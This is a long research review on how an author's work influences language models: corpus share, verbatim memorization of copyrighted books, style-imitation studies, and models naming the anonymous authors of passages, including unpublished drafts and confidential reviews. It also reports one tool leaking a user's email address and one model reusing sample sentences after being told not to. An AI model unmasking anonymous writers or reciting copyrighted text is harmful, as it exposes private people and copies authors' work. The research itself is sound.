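An author's work can take up more of the corpus than she wrote, most obviously through copies, since newspapers syndicate columns and websites repost them. But developers try to remove duplicates before training. Gwern warns in *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* that even an original essay might be deleted if it contains long quotations from elsewhere. Exact copies may therefore add little, while paraphrases would be more likely to survive.

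Other people's discussion of an author's work may influence a model more than the work itself. Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, argues that models are trained on much more text about popular blog posts than text from the posts themselves. His example is "glue work", a term that Tanya Reilly popularized for the poorly rewarded coordination that holds a team together. When he asked GPT-5 about coordination work, it used the term immediately. One answer is weak evidence, but it shows how an author's framing could enter a model's default answers through thousands of people who never read the original. Imitators could spread a style in a similar way. Influence of this kind no longer depends on the author's own text, and some of the people who repeat her framing will be arguing against her.

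Gwern notes that researchers also often train on Wikipedia and scientific papers many times more than on other text, and can't recall a fiction collection that was treated similarly. Gwern also suspects that models keep fiction separate from fact, since they never suggest Harry Potter's Floo Network to someone who is late for work. If this is right, Dawkins's popular science should influence default answers more than Rushdie's novels, even if both men had written the same amount. Gwern is an experienced observer, but these are guesses rather than measurements.

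An author has the best chance of influencing a model on subjects that few people write about. If the corpus contained 100 million tokens about the price of parking and the essayist wrote one million of them, her share would be 1%. If other people's quotations and paraphrases added four tokens for every one of hers, her ideas would account for nearly 5%, and if developers also gave all of that text triple weight, the figure would be about 13%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an author with a negligible share of the corpus could have a noticeable share of one subject. This is consistent with Alexander's report that when he asks GPT about a question that interests him, it occasionally refers him to one of his own old posts. However, GPT could have found the post through a web search, and citing him is different from agreeing with him.

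Neither Goedecke nor Gwern expects authors to reshape the assistant. Goedecke agrees with Alexander that writing to change a model's personality is pointless, because companies will probably take control of the process if it works. Gwern thinks the strong character installed by post-training already defeats many attempts to manipulate models with specially written text. However, companies have less reason to train models on parking policy than on religion, so a model could keep an author's opinion on a narrow topic like parking even though it would lose their view on God. Pretraining data can still affect the assistant's general behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of AI behaviour to that data changed the finished assistant.

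### Recognition needs far less text

Adapting to a recognized author and tilting the default are separate mechanisms, and dilution weakens the first much less than the second. If the essayist's prior equals her share of the corpus, about one in 2.2 million, then at the illustrative 0.1 units per word, about 146 words of her prose would bring the model to even odds that she wrote them. If the corpus were ten times larger with nothing more by her, her proportional share of the default would fall by a factor of ten, but the model would need only about 23 more words to recognize her.

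The model must first learn the author's habits, and the calculation doesn't show how much text that takes. Whether it learns them depends mainly on how much she has written and how distinctive her writing is, not on whether other people's writing agrees with hers. To shift the model's default opinion on a subject, her views must compete with everyone else's and then persist through post-training. Cowen's hope that models will know him is therefore much easier to achieve through training text than Gwern's hope of influencing what they become.

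## How much of an author's text models store

The clearest sign that a model has learned an author's text is that it can continue one of her passages word for word. Researchers can test this most precisely on models whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are public, because they can compute the probability of any continuation instead of generating text until it appears.

Researchers usually test whether a model has stored a passage by giving it the opening and multiplying together the probabilities it assigns to each token of the true continuation. For example, they might give it the first four words of the essayist's line "Free parking is a rent holiday for cars". If each word is one token, a model that has stored the line might give "rent" a probability of 90%, then "holiday" 95%, "for" 98% and "cars" 90%. The product is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 75%. A model that has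 never seen the line might give the same words 0.3%, 5%, 30% and 10%, for a product of about 1 in 220,000.

A test of whether a model has stored a text needs more than four words, because a good model can guess many short phrases. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). A model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would produce all 50 about once in 200 tries, and at 80% about once in 70,000. Shorter matches can be mistaken for memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model, OLMo 2 32B, on 10-token continuations from Wikipedia. The model reproduced text outside its training data about 24% as often as text from its training data.

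### Two hundred books

The most detailed measurements of individual books come from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked half the books at random. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

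Each test measured the probability that a model, given 50 tokens from a book, would produce the next 50. The researchers repeated the test every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a continuation as memorized if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A book's score is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one memorized continuation.

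To check that such probabilities could not arise by chance, they ran the test on books published after Llama's training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every continuation in Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* had a probability below a trillionth of the threshold.

The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, and for Phi 4, a smaller model that Microsoft trained without whole copyrighted books.

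| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|
| J. K. Rowling, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96% | 1.7% |
| George Orwell, *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 81% | 5.1% |
| Stephen Covey, *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People* | 36% | 0.3% |
| Howard Zinn, *A People's History of the United States* | 26% | 1.0% |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates, *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 14% | 0.7% |
| Sheryl Sandberg, *Lean In* | 11% | 0.9% |
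| Malcolm Gladwell, *Blink* | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| Steven Pinker, *Enlightenment Now* | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates, *The Water Dancer* | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates, *The Beautiful Struggle* | 0% | 0% |
| Mika Brzezinski, *Knowing Your Value* | 0% | 0% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that the researchers regenerated a nearly exact copy of the whole book from its first few words. The score for *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is lower partly because the file included a foreword and an appendix that the model had not memorized. But most of the 200 books scored below 2%, and the researchers often recovered little from the low-scoring ones beyond the copyright notice. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3.

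Different models can also store very different amounts of the same book. Qwen 2.5 72B, a Chinese model of about the same size, scored 31% on *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 16%.

Most essayists and public figures in the table score well below the novelists, and scores can vary widely among a single author's books. Coates's three scores are 14%, 0.9% and 0%, though Meta had all three books. *We Were Eight Years in Power* reprints essays from *The Atlantic*, so copies of those essays were already online, which may explain some of the gap. An author who tested only one of her books could badly misjudge how much of her work the model had stored.

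The low scores are also minimums, because a model can reproduce more of a book when given a longer opening. Llama 3.1 70B's score on Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with a 50-token opening to nearly 80% with an 800-token one. But the score for Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her* stayed low however much of the text the researchers supplied.

### Copies, quotations and fame

Phi 4's scores suggest how much of a book a model can memorize without training on the book itself. In *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it had memorized passages in only four small areas, which included lines Coates quotes from the King James Bible and from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. A book's score can therefore include other people's words. A model can also memorize an author's best-known lines from websites. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two stretches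 of *Beloved*, and both contain famous quotations that many sites repeat.

Phi 4 is too small for a fair comparison with Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 2 13B is closer to Phi 4 in size, and Meta did train it on Books3. Having the full text made a large difference for Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where Llama 2 13B scored 22.5% and Phi 4 scored 5.1%, but hardly any for Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, where they scored 1.5% and 0.7%.

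Several 2026 studies, including *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues), also found long passages of famous books in commercial models. In that study, books with more Goodreads ratings tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.70). Cooper objects that its scores count matches of only five words, many of which could be coincidences, but accepts the longest passages as genuine.

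Liu and colleagues also searched two large collections of web text for the longest passages. About 90% of those over 150 words had no exact match, which they took as evidence that companies had trained on complete books. But when the search ignored capitals and punctuation, only about 13% were still missing. Most of these passages were therefore on the web in nearly the same form, and the minority that were still missing are stronger evidence of training on complete books.

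Famous books differ from obscure ones in many ways besides the number of copies. To isolate the effect of copies, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on web text with inserted passages. They randomly chose how many times each passage appeared, from 0 to 256. Some passages came from popular and unpopular books on Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright works. When passages appeared equally often, a book's popularity made no noticeable difference to how much the smaller model memorized, and only a slight difference for the larger one. Fame probably increases how much of an author's text a model stores mainly by increasing the number of copies in the training data.

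The effect of repetition depended on the size of the corpus, and the same passages had a weaker effect on the model among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. In the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage made it measurably easier for the 8-billion-parameter model to predict, but a difference in word-for-word recall appeared only at 16 copies. The same proportion in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be 2,400 copies, and few newspaper columns have been reprinted that often. This is only a rough guide, because larger models need fewer copies, but it suggests that a model could become better at predicting the essayist's prose long before it could recite any of it.

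Timing mattered as well. When passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them.

### Counting an author in the training data

Researchers can count how often an author appears in a model's training corpus only if they can search it, as they can for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that covers 5 trillion tokens and, on one large corpus, counts a phrase's occurrences in under 20 milliseconds on average. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) extended it into OLMoTrace, a tool that finds training text matching a model's output. If an OLMo model called free parking "a rent holiday for cars", the essayist could check whether those words were in its corpus and who had written them.

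She would have more trouble tracing an idea, because OLMoTrace matches exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared, and for longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first. OLMoTrace would probably miss a paraphrase of the essayist's argument for the same reason.

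Names are hard to count accurately. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used infini-gram to count the names of medical diagnoses, notes that a capital letter or a leading space changes the result, so researchers have to add up the variants. People also go by initials or nicknames, and some share a name with someone else. Even a perfect count would mostly measure how often others mention the author. A column she wrote might include her name once, in the byline, while a news story about her might repeat it ten times. Searching for a sample of her sentences would better estimate how much of her own prose is in the corpus.

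General prominence is also not a reliable substitute for counting. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared how often entities such as people and places appear in Wikidata, a public database of facts, with how often they appear in Dolma, an open training corpus, and found a correlation of only 0.29. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that a few countries, such as the United States and France, dominate mentions in OLMo 2's corpus, while most of the 215 countries and territories it counted appear far less often. Mentions of authors are probably also concentrated on a few names.

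Outsiders cannot make these counts for most commercial models because the companies do not disclose their full corpora. An author can search an open corpus and assume that a company's undisclosed one is similar, or check a list released through a lawsuit, as Richard Coyne did. Neither method shows how many copies of the author's work the undisclosed corpus contains or how much text by others discusses that work.

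### What a model knows about people it reads about often

The more often a fact appears in training, the more likely a model is to recall it. Researchers were studying this link by 2022. According to *LMEnt* (2025), early work estimated frequency by counting documents or terms that appeared together. The paper proposes counting mentions of the entity itself, which it finds more accurate than matching strings. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined an OLMo model at six points in its training and found that frequent facts were already easier to recall early on, and that this relationship strengthened as training continued.

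Those results are correlations, but Wei and colleagues also inserted invented biographies at random, which makes cause and effect clearer. After 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus could supply a missing detail almost every time when given the rest of the text, but did much worse when given only the person's name.

A model trained on many paraphrases of each biography recalled more when given only the person's name than a model trained on identical copies, at least when the biographies were repeated many times. This fits Goedecke's argument that a model learns about an author's ideas largely from other people's discussion of them. But these experiments tested facts such as where someone was born or studied, which are much simpler than a person's outlook.

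### Stored sentences and ordinary replies

A model can also memorize a person's words without forming a usable picture of the person. Wei and colleagues inserted conversations in which each speaker had a random username and a set of traits, such as hobbies. The models memorized the conversations but did little better than chance at matching a username to one of ten descriptions. When they had to match a description to a username, their best result was 34%, compared with 10% for guessing, on conversations that appeared 64 times. Larger models may well make these connections more easily.

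Some stored text would almost never appear in a reply. In their 2026 follow-up, Cooper and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities for books in its training data with those for similar books it had not seen. For every book they tested, a 50-token continuation with a probability above 10⁻²¹, an average of about 38% per token, was too likely to be explained by ordinary predictability. The model had clearly retained something, but a user would need around a billion trillion attempts to see a passage at that threshold.

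Even the highly memorized books were tested under conditions quite unlike a chat. Each test began with 50 tokens of the author's own prose, which a stranger's question about parking would not include. The models were also built to continue text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that Llama 3.1 70B had some post-training, so it was not strictly a base model, but it was separate from the "Instruct" version that Meta made for conversation. If someone asks for the essayist's style, recited sentences may make the imitation look better than it is.

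Storage is also a poor guide to agreement, because the same model stores text by authors who contradict each other. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 26% of Zinn's history, which dwells on the victims of American power, and 5% of Pinker's defence of modern progress. We can't tell from those percentages which author's views, if either's, its default answers would be closer to.

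## How well models imitate an author's style

A model can learn how an author writes without memorizing any of her sentences, so we can't tell from memorization scores alone whether it can imitate her style. A more direct test is to ask the model for an imitation and have someone judge it.

### Fifty authors and three chatbots

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared how well trained writers and three chatbots imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf, Margaret Atwood and Sally Rooney. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, produced excerpts of up to 450 words in these authors' styles, as did GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

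The writers and the models received the same instructions, with 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage. They had to write their own version of that passage. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. Readers then compared a human excerpt with a model's without knowing which was which. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured the author's voice. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online.

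In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 of the authors, all living, on that author's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. They left the test passages out of the training data.

| Method | Readers | Style: odds ratio | Style: chose the model | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: chose the model |
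|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Expert | 0.16 | 29% | 0.13 | 27% |
| Prompting | General | 1.06 | 51% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuning | Expert | 8.16 | 74% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuning | General | 16.65 | 80% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the model's excerpt 74% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 74 to 26, or about 2.85, and the odds of choosing the human excerpt are 26 to 74, or about 0.35. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, which is about 8. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human excerpt. The experts' odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means they chose the model's excerpt a little under three times as often as the human one, not eight times as often. The paper gives the percentages for fine-tuning, and those for prompting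 can be calculated in the same way.

General readers had no clear preference on style after prompting, but this doesn't show that the imitations were equally good, because the readers barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, general readers scored 0.10 and experts 0.58. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons judges gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. An author judging an imitation of her own work probably reads more like the experts.

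### Fame was not enough

All 50 authors were well known, and the models had probably learned from a great deal of text by and about them. The models also had 20 sample excerpts to work from. The experts still preferred the human imitation about 71% of the time, which fits the complaints of writers such as Salman Rushdie about chatbots' attempts at their styles. An author's fame alone was not enough for the models to produce a convincing imitation on request. But the human imitations were strong, and the experts still preferred the models' versions in nearly three in ten comparisons, so the models had clearly learned something about the authors' styles.

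Rushdie was also one of the 30 authors whose books the researchers used for fine-tuning. Readers preferred the style of the fine-tuned model's excerpts to that of the human-written ones more often than not for 29 of the 30 authors, and the median win rate across authors was 83%.

The amount of fine-tuning text made almost no difference. The correlation between the size of an author's collected works and the improvement from fine-tuning was below 0.1, even though, judging by the costs, the largest training run was about twelve times the size of the smallest. Every author in the group had published whole books, so the result doesn't show how little text is enough. The study also did not vary the amount of an author's work in pretraining, which could still matter.

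GPT-4o had probably been pretrained on many of these books, so its difficulty may have come more from a habit of writing like a chatbot than from a lack of knowledge. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which is consistent with this explanation. The prompted excerpts that Pangram rated most likely to be AI-generated also did worst with expert readers. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect after prompting and almost none of it after fine-tuning.

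Fine-tuning could therefore have helped both by teaching the model the author's voice and by removing the chatbot's clichés. If most of the benefit came from removing clichés, a model fine-tuned on Ian McEwan might also imitate Atwood better than an ordinary chatbot does. Running the same test on this mismatched model would show how much of the improvement came from training on the particular author's writing.

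Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) warn in *EDITORS Know Your Style!* that a model fine-tuned on one author's books may memorize what the author writes about rather than how they write, and that prompting tends to capture surface markers. A passage full of fog and orphans may pass for Dickens even if none of its sentences are built like his. Chakrabarty and colleagues limited this problem by giving both sides the same content to write about and checking that the fine-tuned models' excerpts did not copy the books.

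A much smaller model can also be trained towards a style from very little of an author's work. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, 2025) used one novel each by Twain, Austen, Dickens and Hardy as the target, and rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model when an automatic judge found its stories closer to the novel. The trained model averaged 0.89 out of 1 for style and beat other open models. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the same judge was used for both training and the final scores.

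### Newer models and ordinary people

The chatbots in the reader study date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them several times. Current models might imitate an author much better, but nobody appears to have repeated the study with them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's 2026 paper doesn't settle the question, because it uses the same group of writers and the same three models. Chakrabarty and colleagues point to a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages, but the quiz didn't test whether the passages sounded like a given author.

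In newer tests, models imitate ordinary people and software judges the results. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models released by January 2026 on 100 Amazon reviewers. Each model read three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a review of a different kind of product in that person's style.

To score the results, Gupta and Ishihara used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers. Its developers trained it on Reddit posts so that texts by the same person would get similar lists. The distance between two real reviews averaged 0.20 when the same person had written both and 0.37 when different people had. The cutoff that best separated the two cases was about 0.265, so an imitation counted as a success if its distance from the reviewer's own texts was below that.

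| Model | Average distance from the reviewer | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.48 | 0% |

GPT 5.2 Pro, the sixth model, also had no successes. Most of the models wrote reviews that were further from the target than a typical stranger's review. Their imitations clustered together, away from the human reviews, which suggests that each model's own habits outweighed what it took from the samples. The imitations were this poor even though Gupta and Ishihara had picked the 100 most consistent writers from a pool of 2,144. Consistent reviewers were easier for five of the six models to imitate, but having an unusual style made no reliable difference.

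Gemini's lead depended heavily on copying. Across all its reviews under the simpler prompt, 743 sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples. Comparing one half of each reviewer's real work with the other half produced only 58 exact matches, and no other model had more than 47. When a second prompt included an instruction not to copy, Gemini still reused 690 sentences. It sometimes made small changes, such as replacing "fitbit" with "the developers" in one reviewer's sentence, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part".

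An essayist who pasted three of her columns into a chat and got back her own phrases in a new order might well think the model had mastered her style. The software also counted copied phrases as successful imitation. An imitation test therefore needs a separate check for copied wording, especially if the model is given samples of the author's writing.

A test of even newer models gave better results. *Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) reused data from an experiment in which 81 people wrote personal texts such as apologies, condolences and wedding vows. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each received one text by a participant and the participant's plan for another, then wrote the second text in that person's style. The researchers compared the result with a different text by the same person that the models had not received.

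They used the same style program as Gupta and Ishihara but reported similarity, so higher scores mean a closer match. Two texts by the same person averaged 0.70. Drafts by o4-mini, an older OpenAI model that had seen no sample, scored 0.50, and participants who edited those drafts to sound like themselves raised the score only to 0.55. GPT-5.5 reached 0.65 and Claude 0.64 with very little copying, closing about three-quarters of the gap between the older model's drafts and the person's own writing.

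This is progress, but some of it may have come from the models sounding less like a chatbot rather than more like the participant. Wedding vows by a different participant might also have scored well above 0.50, and comparing the scores would show how much of the improvement came from imitating the individual. The participants' plans also gave the models useful content. The two studies differ in their models, text types and scoring methods, so we can't tell from them exactly how much imitation improved between January and May 2026.

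### Some kinds of writing are easier than others

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested how well six somewhat older models imitate 400 everyday authors in four kinds of writing. They gave each model a summary of a real text and, in the main test, five other samples by the same person. A classifier trained on the authors' real writing then predicted who had written the result. The table shows how often the right author was among the classifier's top five predictions, for real texts and for imitations by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

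| Kind of writing | Authors to choose from | Real texts | Imitation without samples | Imitation with five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 95% | 88% | 92% |
| Emails | 150 | 80% | 29% | 60% |
| Reddit posts | 100 | 90% | 19% | 36% |
| Blogs | 100 | 96% | 20% | 44% |

Gemini scored very well on news, but it did almost as well without any samples of the journalist's writing. Journalists tend to cover particular subjects, so the summary alone gave the classifier enough information to identify the journalist. The samples made a larger difference for emails, Reddit posts and blogs, but the imitations remained much harder to attribute than the real texts. In a second test, other classifiers judged whether an imitation and the original text had the same author. With five samples, Gemini passed 97% of the time for news but only 21% for blogs.

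An essayist who always writes about cities could overestimate how well a chatbot imitates her style. If it writes a column about parking that seems recognizably hers, the resemblance may come mostly from the subject. She would learn more by asking for a column in her style on a subject she has never covered, such as deep-sea fishing.

When Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples from two to ten, the scores hardly changed, and they concluded that the models often fell back on a generic style. Larger collected works likewise did not improve fine-tuning, although the two findings involve very different amounts of text.

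### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies isolates the effect of an author's presence in the training data. The reader study and the studies of reviewers and everyday writers all supplied writing samples, and only the reader study included famous authors. Its results can't be compared with those for reviewers, because expert readers judged the imitations of famous novelists, while software judged the imitations of reviewers.

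Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and for tweets in the style of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. The prompts named the person and the topic but gave no examples. Classifiers could easily tell the imitations from the originals, even with only eight measures of style. The most useful measure was how predictable the wording was.

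The models also got the politicians' tone wrong. On a scale from 0 for very negative to 100 for very positive, the median real tweet scored about 20 for both Obama and Trump. The models' Obama tweets scored between 78 and 97. Alsadhan suggests that post-training gives models a bias towards positivity. That can't be the whole explanation, because not all three models made Trump too positive. GPT-4o's median for him was 76 and Claude's was 34, but Gemini's was only 3.

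Everyone in that study was famous, so it can't show whether fame helped. No published study seems to have asked models to imitate both famous and obscure writers from their names alone, under the same prompt. Researchers could do this with an open model such as OLMo, whose training corpus is searchable. They would choose columnists who write about similar subjects but differ greatly in how much of their work the corpus contains. They would give the model each name, along with some invented names, and compare the results with columns the real writers published after training ended. If exposure matters, the model should better imitate columnists with more work in the corpus. The invented names would show how closely a generic columnist's style matches the real columns.

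*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) compared pictures made by image generators with training images by the artist being imitated. Similarity was around 0.2 for artists with few images in the training data and rose for artists with more. Similarity for faces also rose with the number of training images, but started near zero. Text models probably show some similar effect, but visual style and prose style differ enough that the amount of training data needed could be very different.

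### The voice people get without asking

Even if a model could imitate an author perfectly on request, that would be little evidence of how it writes in ordinary chats. An essayist who asks whether her town should charge for parking, without asking for an answer in her own style, gets the assistant's usual voice, which is itself recognizable.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained to distinguish answers by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. Each chatbot's style therefore probably doesn't change much from one conversation to the next.

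Current models still have these habits. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models and asked other models to name the company behind each text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The explanations cited clichés and invented quotations as signs of Gemini, for example. For eight other developers, the models were right at most 35% of the time, and they usually mistook the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude. So models from different companies can write in similar styles, possibly because some developers train their models on other companies' output.

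Some of the habits are as small as a preference for em dashes. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that Meta's Llama models used none in tens of thousands of words, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models used them often. Telling a model to stop using them worked much better for some models than for others. A model that keeps a habit after the user objects to it is likely to keep it when the user says nothing about style.

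The imitation studies also suggest that GPT 5.2 is unlikely to write much like a particular author because of something it learned in pretraining, since it kept its usual style even when it was given three reviews and explicitly asked to copy their style. An author who finds that ordinary replies sound like her may already write in a style close to the model's, as Marcus Olang thinks many educated Kenyans do. Or she may be responding to a shared framing or opinion, which a style test would not pick up.

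A good imitation also shows that the model can write in an author's style when asked, but not how often it does so unprompted. The fine-tuned models are even less representative of everyday use, since almost nobody uses a chatbot trained on their own writing.

A better test for ordinary chats would ask plain questions that don't request a style, and measure whether the replies are closer to the essayist's prose than to other columnists' prose on the same subject. The questions should not use her wording or include samples of her writing, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came close to people's styles after seeing a single short text from each person. A famous novelist who uploads a chapter may get some of her style back because the model is imitating the chapter, as it would for an unpublished novelist.

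## Can a model tell who wrote a passage?

If an author doesn't give her name in a chat, the model can treat her as a particular person only if it identifies her from her prose. The journalist Kelsey Piper tests whether new models can do this by pasting in her unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. According to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was the first model to get every answer right.

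Piper described the tests in April 2026, in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*.

| Piper's unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a column on a Ukrainian TV comedy (125 words) | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| Progress report on a school pupil | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
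| Fantasy novel (about 500 words) | Piper | K. J. Parker | not given |
| College application essay from 15 years ago | Piper | Piper | not given |

The column is the easiest case, since few people write political columns and Piper has published many. The film review is more surprising because she had never published one. A week earlier, the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, had firmly attributed the review to Elizabeth Sandifer. The college essay describes a school debate, and Piper has written elsewhere about debating, so the subject may have helped the model identify her.

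Piper had turned memory off, kept personal information out of her settings and used incognito mode so that Claude couldn't read her account details. She got the same answer to the column test through the API, and a friend got it on his own computer.

These precautions matter because information about the user can influence the model's answer. One of her readers repeated the test and at first got Alexander and Yglesias, then realized that the preferences Claude reads before every chat listed both as favourite writers. After deleting the list, the reader repeatedly got Piper. Desai and colleagues found a more direct leak. In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model quoted the account holder's email address while naming them as the author of a text they had written.

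### A minor blogger and a columnist

In *Claude knows who you are*, Patrick Stevens repeated the experiment because he considers himself one of the least prominent people to have written anything online. He cleared his custom instructions, changed his account name to "Unknown Visitor" and gave Claude Opus 4.7 two new paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move. Claude reliably named him, though he estimates that its training data contained perhaps three passing comments linking him to the sport.

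His prompt may have helped, because it told Claude that other copies of the model had already identified him from his writing, which implies that a model could know who he is. Stevens checked this by giving Claude the introduction without the jiu-jitsu, and could not get it to name him. The introduction alone was therefore not enough, but it could still have narrowed the candidates.

The *Washington Post* columnist Megan McArdle looked for the shortest passage Claude needed to identify her as the author. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes her results. Claude needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she had begun almost 20 years earlier, 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel, and as few as 124 words of her eulogy for her mother. She had removed some of the most specific biographical details from the eulogy, but it was still a personal text about her family. The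 124-word result also comes from the most revealing passage, so a typical passage might need to be much longer.

None of the three writers gives a full count of attempts and failures. Piper does report that when she tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, Claude couldn't identify who wrote them.

### Guesses that lean towards prolific writers

When given messages that one of Piper's friends had written in a private chat channel, Claude wrongly named two other members of the channel, one of whom was Piper. She thinks friends pick up each other's habits of style, and that this resemblance led to Claude's error. But Claude may also name Piper too readily. Another blogger who tried the test reported that Claude had confidently attributed the blogger's own most-read post to Piper.

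Piper's own tests can't measure how often this happens, because she mostly tested her own drafts. Suppose Claude named her as the author of 90% of the texts she wrote and 1% of those she didn't. Her results would look almost perfect, but if she had written one in every thousand texts that people submitted, only about 8% of the texts that Claude attributed to her would be hers.

Olli Järviniemi is a Finnish researcher who posts on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. For *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, he gave Claude two short messages about testing its ability to identify people, one of which mentioned a list of Finns. In 30 attempts, Claude named him 12 times, called him "Oliver Järviniemi" once, and named Kaj Sotala, another Finnish LessWrong writer, 17 times. Järviniemi's impression is that Claude names Sotala more readily, but that enough evidence can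 overcome this.

He also tried a sentence about a topic that had come up in a discussion with the writer's mother. The sentence contained almost no evidence of who wrote it. When Claude agreed to guess, its most common answer seemed to be Scott Alexander, as the earlier calculation of author probabilities would predict with so little evidence in the text.

### Eighteen thousand texts

Desai and colleagues ran a much larger test with newer models and known error rates. They collected 18,677 texts and asked several models to name each author. The models had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates, so they could use only the text and what they had learned in training.

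Most of the texts were reviews written in 2020 for ICML, a machine learning conference. The conference never published these reviews or revealed who had written which, so the models can't have memorized the answers. Only one of the researchers, who had helped run the conference, handled these reviews. Six people volunteered another 398 reviews that they had written. The remaining texts appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often four of the models named the right author.

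| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 56% | 49% | 22% | 38% |
| Volunteers' reviews | 398 | 56% | 41% | 9% | 41% |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21% | 15% | 13% | 17% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31% | 17% | 5% | 10% |
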